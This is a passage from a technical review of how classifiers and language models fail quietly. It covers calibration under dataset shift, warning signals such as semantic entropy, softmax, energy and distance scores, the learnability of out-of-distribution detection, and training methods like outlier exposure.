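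Hekler and colleagues found that shifts generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups. This brings the two closer together in a network that starts out underconfident, so the newer networks' improvement does not mean that they adjusted their confidence correctly. For example, if a network's accuracy falls from 86% to 76% while its average confidence falls from 77% to 74%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, even though confidence fell less than a third as much as accuracy.

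This may also explain why recalibration can make calibration worse under a shift. Recalibrating an underconfident network on ordinary photographs raises its confidence, which removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But it raised the error of EVA, another of the newer networks, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of distortion.

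Larger changes can still cause severe miscalibration. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs had calibration error above 55% on sketches of the same classes before any correction. The paper's method often reduced it to below 15%. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, temperature scaling improved calibration on clear images but not on cloudy ones. Under moderate cloud, average calibration error rose with temperature scaling from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. The researchers trained only the final layers of these models, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

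Testers can control the strength of blur and artificial clouds, but a real change of hospital or camera may have other effects. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with natural shifts, including new scanners, different tissue stains and photographs from other places. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted data. For single models, adding a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the recalibration data was the most effective adjustment. But methods that improved calibration on shifted data often made it worse on ordinary data, so a tester who checks only one could choose the wrong method.

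Hekler and colleagues warn against applying results from web photographs to medicine. On four collections of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new. A hospital would have to measure calibration on its own kind of image.

### Fine-tuned language models

Researchers have often found that language models are well calibrated after pretraining and overconfident after fine-tuning. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 models fine-tuned for chat on five multiple-choice datasets, with two wordings of the instructions. It measured a model's confidence as the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not significantly better calibrated (the correlation between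 accuracy and calibration error was −0.21).

Confidence could still separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that always gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.8 to wrong ones could be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would catch every error. The models that answered more questions correctly also tended to be better at this separation, with a correlation of 0.83:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for right against wrong answers |
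| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Mixtral is an exception to the trend. To test whether the separation was useful, Plaut and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining, and minus one or minus two for a wrong answer. They used only 20 labeled questions to choose a threshold below which the model would abstain. Scores were substantially higher with this threshold than when the model answered every question.

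They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information in a model's probabilities without erasing it. Their experiments support the claim that the information survives more directly than the claim that fine-tuning distorts it, because they tested only fine-tuned models and relied on earlier work for the comparison with pretrained ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides better evidence on the distortion. It measures confidence over the meanings of possible answers, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. By this measure, pretrained models were calibrated across several question-answering tasks, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration, as did having a model write out its reasoning before answering.

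All the models that Plaut and colleagues tested are now at least two years old, and they answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The exact figures may therefore not hold for current models, though Moore's 2026 study found that overconfidence has persisted. Multiple-choice questions with one right option also don't show how confident a model would be when given nonsense.

Developers can recalibrate a fine-tuned model, but language models have the same difficulty with shifts as image classifiers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a calibration method for reasoning models after moving it to other groups of languages, and it cut calibration error from 0.14 for raw token probabilities to 0.08. But a variant that had done well on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities when the researchers moved it between kinds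 of math problem. A developer who had tested the variant only on familiar problems would have expected it to improve calibration.

### Recognizing the dataset instead of the failure

A warning signal can score well just by detecting which collection an input came from. In Aguilar and colleagues' test, the fourth hospital's slides differed so strongly in color from the training slides that an alarm based on color would have separated the hospitals easily. But the new slides each still had a right answer, and the network's AUROC on them rose from 0.754 to 0.984 when the researchers converted all the slides to a common set of stain colors. The color alarm would have flagged slides that the network classified correctly and missed its mistakes on slides with familiar colors.

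Questions can similarly contain clues to whether they are answerable, so Kazei compared probes with classifiers that had no access to the model's internals. If such a classifier can separate nonsense questions from answerable ones, a high AUROC for the model's warning signal is weak evidence that the signal reflects the limits of the model's knowledge.

### Old test items and unreliable graders

Test items can also enter the training data of later models. A model trained on a published list of invented diseases might learn that those diseases are fake but still describe new invented ones with confidence. Its measured rate of quiet failures would fall even though its behavior on other inputs stayed the same. Jung and Gonen designed their program so that other researchers can generate new names in any subject. Questions about obscure facts are no longer unfamiliar if their answers enter the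 training data.

Grading errors distort low failure rates most. Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of the responses in the worked example. Among the 455 accepted answers to ordinary inputs, it would mark about 22 right answers as wrong and miss about one of the 15 real errors, which would raise the measured selective risk from 3.3% to about 8%. On the nonsense inputs, it would mistake some accepted answers for refusals and some refusals for accepted answers, but the measured failure rate would only fall from 65% to about 63.5%. A grader may therefore be accurate enough to show that a model often fails on nonsense but too unreliable to show that it rarely fails on ordinary inputs.

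Even mechanical grading involves choices. Plaut and colleagues used a program to find the chosen letter in each response. If the program found no answer, they counted the response as wrong and set its confidence to zero. This is reasonable, since such a response doesn't help a user, but it also makes these errors trivial to detect from confidence. The effect was probably small, because only the weaker models often failed to use the requested format.

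### What no failures in 100 trials means

If a tester finds no quiet failures in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials is (1 − *b*)¹⁰⁰, where *b* is the true rate, and this is just under 5% when *b* is 3%. After *m* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*m*, so showing that failures occur less than once in 1,000 inputs would take about 3,000 trials without one.

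Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact version of this calculation that also works when some trials fail. With *k* failures in *m* trials, the upper limit is the value of *b* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%. For the 15 errors among 455 accepted answers, the limit is about 5%, compared with the measured error rate of 3.3%.

The calculation assumes that the tester fixed the threshold beforehand. A tester who tries 13 thresholds and reports the best has 13 chances of a lucky result. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the thresholds it tries. The trials must also be independent. One hundred questions about invented battles with similar names may give much less evidence than 100 unrelated questions.

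Dividing a test set into families leaves fewer examples in each. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on different skin types. Their test set had several thousand images, enough to measure overall accuracy, but only 109 showed one of the darker types, too few to estimate reliably how much the copies differed on it. With 798 images of another type, they found differences that were unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), although they describe this result as exploratory.

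## Which warning signals catch quiet failures, and which miss them?

Unlike a tester, someone using a model usually doesn't know the right answers in advance, so a warning has to come from something else, such as the wording of the answer, the model's probabilities, its internal numbers, or the other inputs that arrive around the same time. Users, developers and engineers have different levels of access, so they can't all use the same signals.

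### The wording of a single answer

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, published in August 2026, audits the language model that Apple ships on its devices, which has about 3 billion parameters. App developers can send the model questions but can't see its probabilities. It answered 69% of 110 false-premise questions with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and declined or challenged the rest. It declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions in the same test, so it was not cautious in general.

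The researchers then looked for anything in the answers that could have warned a user. They took 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high confidence, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and measured 15 visible features of each, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. A classifier trained on these features separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.548, barely better than chance. Gemma's AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.542, so the audit's figures don't quite support its claim that the Apple model's errors are harder to detect than those of any comparable model.

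The 15 features describe the form of an answer, not its content, so a user who knows the subject could still notice a wrong date or name. The result applies to users who have to judge an answer by how it reads, as people usually must when they ask about an unfamiliar subject.

Stated confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones because it hardly varied. On factual questions it averaged 98.8 out of 100, and its AUROC was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance level.

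### Asking the same question five times

A developer who can only send questions and read answers can also ask the same question several times and compare the answers. The audit tested this on trivia questions and maths word problems, alongside signals that need only one answer. The figures are AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Signal | Trivia | Maths problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
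| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging phrases relative to checking phrases | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.749 | 0.789 |

The researchers built a wrapper, a small program that sends the model each question five times and declines to answer if the responses differ too much. On 76 of the false-premise questions, the wrapper cut the share that received a confident invented answer from 75% to 3%. A model that makes up a detail tends to make up a different one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three dates for the same birthday.

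The wrapper also declined most questions that had answers. It let through answers to 28.2% of 103 factual questions, and accuracy rose from 42.7% without the wrapper to 82.8% among the answers it let through. These percentages work out to 44 right and 59 wrong answers without the wrapper, and 24 right and 5 wrong with it, so it removed about 54 wrong answers and 20 right ones. Some of its success on false premises probably comes from declining often in general.

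The wrapper also requires five times as much computing, which uses more battery and takes longer on a phone. Developers can limit this by using it only for questions where an error would be serious.

### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers is easy if each one is a number. Sentences are harder to compare, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. The semantic entropy is then

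SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings:

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- |
| All ten agree | 0 |
| Eight and two | 0.50 |
| Five and five | 0.69 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

When the researchers asked Llama 2 about the function of a protein called STARD10, it described a different function each time, so the entropy was high and the warning was correct. But grouping answers by meaning can also cause false alarms. The model gave two correct answers when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and raised an alarm.

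Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.687. Semantic entropy needs no labeled examples, so it doesn't depend on new questions resembling old ones. But the models all date from 2023, and newer ones make a different mix of errors.

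### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. They point out that it does not help if a model has learned a false claim from its training data and repeats it every time. All the answers then fall into one group, so the entropy is zero, as it would be for a well-known fact.

Sampling several answers to the same question can miss an error that the model repeats. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) report that a model asked which sport Masahito Noto plays answered "baseball" three times, though he plays football. Among questions that a model got wrong in all three attempts, at least two of the wrong answers matched in 16% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. A developer therefore can't assume that a sampling method tested on one model will catch the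 same share of errors on another.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter definition. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They then measured how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions:

| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
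| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Probability that the model gives to "True" when asked to check its answer | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Probe on the model's internals | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. These scores follow almost directly from the definition, because an error counts as self-consistent only if repeated answers agree. The other signals, including the probe on the model's internals, also did worse on these errors, though the definition does not lower their scores in the same way. So the model computes something similar for a repeated error and a right answer.

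The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But this method requires access to the second model's internals and a set of labeled answers to train the probes.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. If that trend continues, sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

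Results on newer models are consistent with this but depend on how researchers group the answers. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that the share of hallucinated responses with zero semantic entropy ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. They grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity, and two long summaries that differ in one figure can easily count as the same. Using the degree of similarity without grouping the answers raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries from 0.49 to 0.75, which indicates that the samples contained much of the information needed to detect hallucinations but the grouping discarded it.

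Token probabilities can also help when all of a model's answers to a question agree. For GPT-5.4 on reading-comprehension questions, a score based on them had an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.481 for semantic entropy. But the score can miss a wrong answer that the model repeats with high token probabilities. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of hallucinations with zero semantic entropy had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct response.

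In longer answers, one false claim often leads to another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long responses by four small Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in the run, and these later claims were nearly four times as numerous. For example, once a response contains an invented battle, the model may supply a commander and a date that fit it, with little variation between samples.

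### Softmax confidence and energy

An ordinary classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same input, so repeating the question is useless. Developers usually start with its highest class probability, known as the maximum softmax probability:

confidence(x) = maxₖ *e*^(zₖ) / Σⱼ *e*^(zⱼ)

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits for the input x. Another common score, energy, uses the total that softmax discards:

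energy(x) = −ln Σⱼ *e*^(zⱼ)

Energy is the negative log of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and a higher value is meant to warn that an input fits no class well. The logits 4, 2 and 0 have an energy of −4.1, and the logits −6, −8 and −10 have an energy of 5.9, although softmax gives a confidence of 0.87 for both. Energy can therefore flag an input that softmax confidence would miss. Its weakness is that training does not directly control the sum.

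Both scores can also flag ordinary inputs. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and a good classifier should divide its probability among those classes. Li and colleagues found that scores based on logits separated such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

### Distance from the training data

An engineer can look at the features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its last layer. The nearest-neighbor distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples:

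d(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x₍ₖ₎)‖

Here φ(x) is the list of features for the input, and x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training example. Using, say, the 100th closest example makes the score less sensitive to a few odd training images.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the average for each class, relative to how much each feature normally varies. A gap of 3 counts for little if a feature's standard deviation is 10, since (3/10)² is 0.09. The same gap counts a hundred times as much if the standard deviation is 1.

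These distances work only if the network computes different features for ordinary and unfamiliar classes. To test how often this holds, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from both kinds of image, labeled as ordinary or unfamiliar. A real detector would not have those labels, so this classifier estimates the best result the features allow. It still made errors on the harder image collections. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 0.95 on the hardest comparison.

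Ordinary distance measures fell short of this limit, partly because they include features that don't help distinguish the new images from the training images. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But those features differed for each collection of new images, so a developer could not choose them without knowing what kind of unusual input to expect.

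### CANARY

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) presents CANARY, a method that combines confidence with distance. It is meant to detect wrong answers, including wrong answers to ordinary images.

Two photographs can have equal confidence but very different features. A network called ViT-B/16 computes 768 features for each photograph and calculates its confidence, a single number, from them. Near any given photograph, the confidence changes in one direction of this 768-dimensional space. A small step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves the confidence almost the same. This argument holds only for small steps, so it shows that confidence could miss some information but not that the missing information is useful.

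CANARY adds information from those other directions in four steps:

1. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, because these mainly separate the classes and confidence already reflects them. For ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 directions.
2. It measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbor among the training images of the predicted class.
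3. It converts both confidence and distance into percentiles, using validation images that the network classified correctly. A low value means that few of those images had lower confidence or a greater distance.
4. It combines the two percentiles, s_conf and s_dist, into the score S = w ln s_conf + (1 − w) ln s_dist. A low score is a warning.

The weight w was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the main networks, so confidence counts for most of the score. Suppose an image has a confidence percentile of 0.6. With w at 0.70, reducing the distance percentile from a typical 0.5 to a suspicious 0.01 lowers S from −0.57 to −1.74. With w at 0.95, the same change lowers S only from −0.52 to −0.72.

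The tests covered five networks and 77 sets of altered images, including blurred photographs, artistic renditions and photographs chosen for being hard to classify. CANARY did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of the 385 pairings of network and image set when scored by the area under the risk-coverage curve, adjusted for each network's accuracy. When scored by AUROC, it did at least as well in 379 pairings, and its largest loss was 0.0002.

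A tiny improvement counts as much as a large one in that tally, and many were tiny. These are average AUROCs for three of the networks:

| Network | Confidence alone | CANARY | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

For ViT-B/16, CANARY correctly ranks about eight more pairs in every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The gains were larger for networks whose confidence was less reliable to begin with, and on natural changes such as renditions. A developer risks little by using CANARY, since it needs no retraining and adds about 50 microseconds per image, but it will not make a weak warning signal strong.

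Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an altered image whose features are typical of the wrong class. Confidence and distance both look normal in that case.

More elaborate readings of a network's internals can be unreliable. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained a detector on patterns in how a CIFAR-10 network's activations change from layer to layer. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.505 for softmax confidence. But the three training runs, which differed only in random seed, scored 0.50, 0.91 and 0.96, so a developer who trained it once might get a detector that does no better than chance.

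### Models that estimate how likely an input is

A density model learns, without labels, to assign high probability to inputs like its training data, but it can also assign high probability to very different inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probability densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. An alarm for low density would have accepted the house numbers and flagged the CIFAR-10 images first.

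Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the higher densities of house-number images to pixel statistics, since these images are smoother and vary less than CIFAR-10 images. Serrà and colleagues (2019) supported this explanation in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. They found that images that compress to smaller files tended to get higher densities, and that correcting for this improved detection. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) attributed the problem to the design of normalizing flows, a family of density models that mostly learn how neighboring pixels relate. Those relations are similar in most photographs, whatever their subject.

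Another explanation is that even a perfect density model can assign high density to an input it would almost never produce. Suppose a model draws each of the 3,072 numbers in a small color image from a standard normal distribution. The image with the highest density is all zeros, which would be uniform gray. But a typical draw lies about 55 units away from it (the square root of 3,072), and the model would practically never draw an image near it. A detector based on this idea flags inputs whose density is either too high or too low to be typical.

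Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) doubt that this is the main cause. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, they argue that photographs of house numbers and of animals hardly overlap, so an accurate model should give the house numbers almost no probability. They think it more likely that the models estimate the densities badly.

Li and colleagues argue that better density estimates would not be enough. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unusual ones come from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 1 and −1 have the same density among ordinary inputs, but 1 is equally likely to come from either distribution, while −1 is about 55 times as likely to be ordinary as unusual. Density under the training distribution can't distinguish the two values because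 it doesn't take into account how unusual inputs are distributed. In their experiments with features from an ImageNet network, making a density model fit the ordinary data less well steadily improved its detection of unusual images.

These explanations are partly compatible. Poor estimation may explain the result on house numbers, where the two kinds of image barely overlap, while the argument about the other distribution matters most when the two kinds do overlap.

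### Testing a whole batch

A weak signal can become strong when a developer combines it over many inputs. Suppose a classifier's confidence on ordinary photographs averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A single photograph with a confidence of 0.87 is unremarkable. But if 400 new photographs average 0.87, the gap is four times the expected random variation in that average (0.15/√400, or 0.0075), and something has almost certainly changed.

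Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared ways to do this in *Failing Loudly*. They used two-sample tests, which estimate how likely two sets of measurements would be to differ as much as they do if both came from the same distribution. One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative curves:

D = maxₜ |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|

where F(t) is the share of values no greater than t. Images contain too many numbers to test directly, so the researchers first reduced each one to a shorter list. The best method overall used the class probabilities from an already trained classifier. It ran a separate test on each class and used a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. Detection generally improved as the batches grew.

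The test does not show which inputs in a batch are unusual, and shrinking the batch to one input does not solve the problem. With a single new value and a large reference set, the test at the usual 5% level only checks whether the value falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of past values. That is an ordinary threshold on one score, so it misses whatever the score misses, and it flags 5% of ordinary inputs.

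The test can also miss a few bad inputs in a large batch. If 10 of 1,000 rows in a surname column are place names, they can change any cumulative share by at most 1 percentage point. With 1,000 rows in each set, the test raises an alarm only when the gap is about 6 points or more. Recruiting many members in Poland would be more likely to set off the alarm, even if the classifier handled their surnames well. After an alarm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest finding the inputs that differ most from the old data and having a person label them to check whether accuracy has fallen.

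### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Suppose a classifier trained on photographs labels both a pencil sketch of a tabby and a sharp photograph of a fluffy dog as "cat". An alarm for unusual inputs should flag the sketch, even though its label is right, while an alarm for wrong answers should flag the photograph of the dog, even though it is an ordinary input.

Signals designed to find images of new classes can fail to find wrong answers on familiar ones. Shin and Kim tested two such signals, nearest-neighbor distance and Mahalanobis distance, on altered images. On ViT-B/16, neither was better than chance at finding the network's wrong answers. Nearest-neighbor distance had an average AUROC of 0.49. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.42, so it ranked right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones slightly more often than not. Confidence alone scored 0.85. Mahalanobis distance did better on ConvNeXt-B,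 where it reached 0.81.

The distinction matters only for inputs that have a right answer, since any answer to a nonsense input is wrong.

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that most detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution, or anything equivalent. Scores based on logits measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its own labels to choose, and distances measure how much the input's features differ from the training features. An input from a new class may not raise either score, as with the airplane given to the cat-dog classifier.

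Some methods treat a network's parameters as uncertain and flag an input when plausible parameter settings disagree about it. With more training data, fewer settings remain plausible, so the disagreement shrinks. In one experiment with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, these methods got worse at detecting other objects as the training set grew. More data should make it easier to recognize unusual inputs, so this result suggests that this kind of uncertainty doesn't measure how unusual an input is.

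The criticism is convincing if a developer needs to detect inputs from new classes. It is weaker if the goal is to catch wrong answers among familiar classes, because uncertainty between labels is then close to the right thing to measure. Shin and Kim found that softmax confidence did better than energy and every distance used alone on the three networks in the table above. Li and colleagues also accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, although it doesn't remove the mismatch.

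### Is there a detector that always works?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is possible in principle. They call it learnable if some algorithm, trained only on ordinary examples, gets as close as desired to the best available rule as the number of examples grows. The same guarantee must hold for every pair of ordinary and OOD distributions under consideration.

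"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no algorithm trained only on ordinary examples can learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs about as well as the best available rule for every possible pair of ordinary and OOD distributions. Two situations can have identical ordinary data but different OOD inputs. In the first, the OOD inputs look nothing like the ordinary data. In the second, most of them fall in a region where ordinary inputs also occur. The best rule accepts inputs from that region in the first situation and may reject them in the second. An algorithm that sees only ordinary examples cannot tell the two situations apart, so it must choose badly in at least one, however many examples it has.

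Detection can be impossible even if ordinary and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For the fully connected networks that Fang and colleagues studied, detection is learnable in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but a small color image can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different values, so the condition is little help in practice. Detection is also learnable, under certain conditions, when there are only finitely many candidates for the distribution of ordinary inputs. Fang and colleagues apply this result to images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data. They conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work in every setting.

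*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) replies that real detectors often work reasonably well despite these pessimistic results. It relaxes the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. Detection then becomes learnable if every OOD input lies more than some known distance τ from every possible ordinary input. The detector accepts an input if it is within τ of a training example and flags it otherwise. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples cover more of the ordinary region.

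Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that, even under the relaxed definition, detection may be impossible if the two kinds of input are separate but can come arbitrarily close together. This disproves an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Some further assumption is necessary, such as a minimum gap between the two kinds of input or a limit on how abruptly the probability density can change.

Whether there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs depends on what the detector measures. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network's features may provide one, which is plausible for telling digits from photographs of animals. But in Li and colleagues' network, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, so there was no gap. No choice of features can create one for a string such as "Hinton", which is both a village and a surname.

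## Can a model be made to fail loudly, and what does that cost?

Developers can try to make quiet failures loud by checking inputs before the model runs, changing how they train the model, or letting the system return something other than an answer. Each method also rejects some inputs that the model would have handled correctly.

### Checking inputs before the model runs

The surname classifier labels any string it receives, so a developer could look the string up in a register of surnames or a gazetteer (a list of place names) before classifying it. Suppose Wolverhampton is missing from the register and the gazetteer includes villages.

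| String | Rule: accept only strings on the register | Rule: reject strings in the gazetteer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolverhampton | Rejects | Rejects |
| xqzjvk | Rejects | Accepts |
| Hinton | Accepts | Rejects |
| A rare surname on neither list | Rejects | Accepts |

Neither rule handles Hinton properly, because it is both a surname and the name of a village. The register accepts it even when someone means the village, and the gazetteer blocks it even when someone means the surname. The register also rejects surnames that no list covers, which are the ones a classifier is most useful for, since people could look up the others.

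A program can check that every pixel value in an image is in the valid range. This would reject the scaled-up images in Hein and colleagues' theorem, but it would accept random noise with ordinary pixel values. Searching the web for a name before a language model answers is a similar check, and it can wrongly reject real but obscure things.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence through training. They added noise images to the training data and minimized

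average loss on real images + λ × average of ln(highest class probability) on noise images

where λ sets the weight of the second term. With ten classes, that term is lowest when each class has a probability of 10%. Half the images in each training step were noise, which the researchers made by shuffling the pixels of real images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result. In a stronger version, they searched for small changes to each noise image that raised the network's confidence, and trained on the changed image.

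These are the average confidences of three networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

The training worked on noise and also on house numbers, which neither network had seen. It did not help on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like CIFAR-10's. Test error on ordinary images changed little, from 8.87% with ordinary training to 8.44% with the stronger version. Scaling inputs up far enough could still restore high confidence, but the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

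### Training on real outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used varied photographs from the web instead of noise. Their method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given one of these photographs. They tested the classifier on kinds of outlier it had not seen in training.

With the alarm set to catch 95% of outliers, outlier exposure cut the share of ordinary images that set it off from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. When the training outliers were photographs distorted with noise, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

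The choice of outliers matters most in specialized fields. *RODEO* (2025) compared outliers for training a detector of abnormal head scans. The AUROC was 0.590 with random noise, 0.618 with ImageNet photographs and 0.873 with outliers generated to suit the task. For CIFAR-10, the generated outliers did about as well as ImageNet photographs (0.874 against 0.873). *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, warns that a system trained on example obstacles may overfit to them and miss new ones.

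Training on a large supply of outliers does not remove the problem. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes for the ordinary images and 800 others for the training outliers. Outlier exposure still had a false-positive rate of 69% on new outliers. A perfect detector would score 0% on this measure, and random guessing would score 95%. The paper's own method lowered the rate to 64% but had a worse AUROC.

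Li and colleagues found a more serious drawback. Outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most new classes, though not handwritten digits. But it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images, which the network should still classify. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of unusual photographs may also give low confidence on a blurred photograph of a cat. Accuracy on ordinary images fell too, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen the weight of the outlier term to keep that drop negligible. A developer who checks only accuracy on ordinary images could therefore miss most of the damage.

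### A "none of these" output

A classifier can also have an extra output for outliers. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) added a sixth output to a network that classifies photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. Shah trained this output on 1,600 unrelated images and tested it on cars, textures and flowers, none of which were in the training data.

| Method | Accuracy on leaves | AUROC, cars | AUROC, flowers |
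| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax confidence | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.415 |
| Five separate yes-or-no outputs | 0.942 | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.826 |
| Extra output for outliers | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The extra output identified outliers almost perfectly, and accuracy on leaves did not fall. Shah treats this result as an upper bound, because developers rarely have labeled outliers when they first train a model. The task may also have been easy, since photographs of apple leaves look like one another and like little else. None of the test images showed leaves from another crop, which would be harder to detect and more likely to appear in a real orchard.

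Training the yes-or-no outputs requires no outliers. Unlike softmax probabilities, these outputs can all be low at once, so the network can in effect reject every label.

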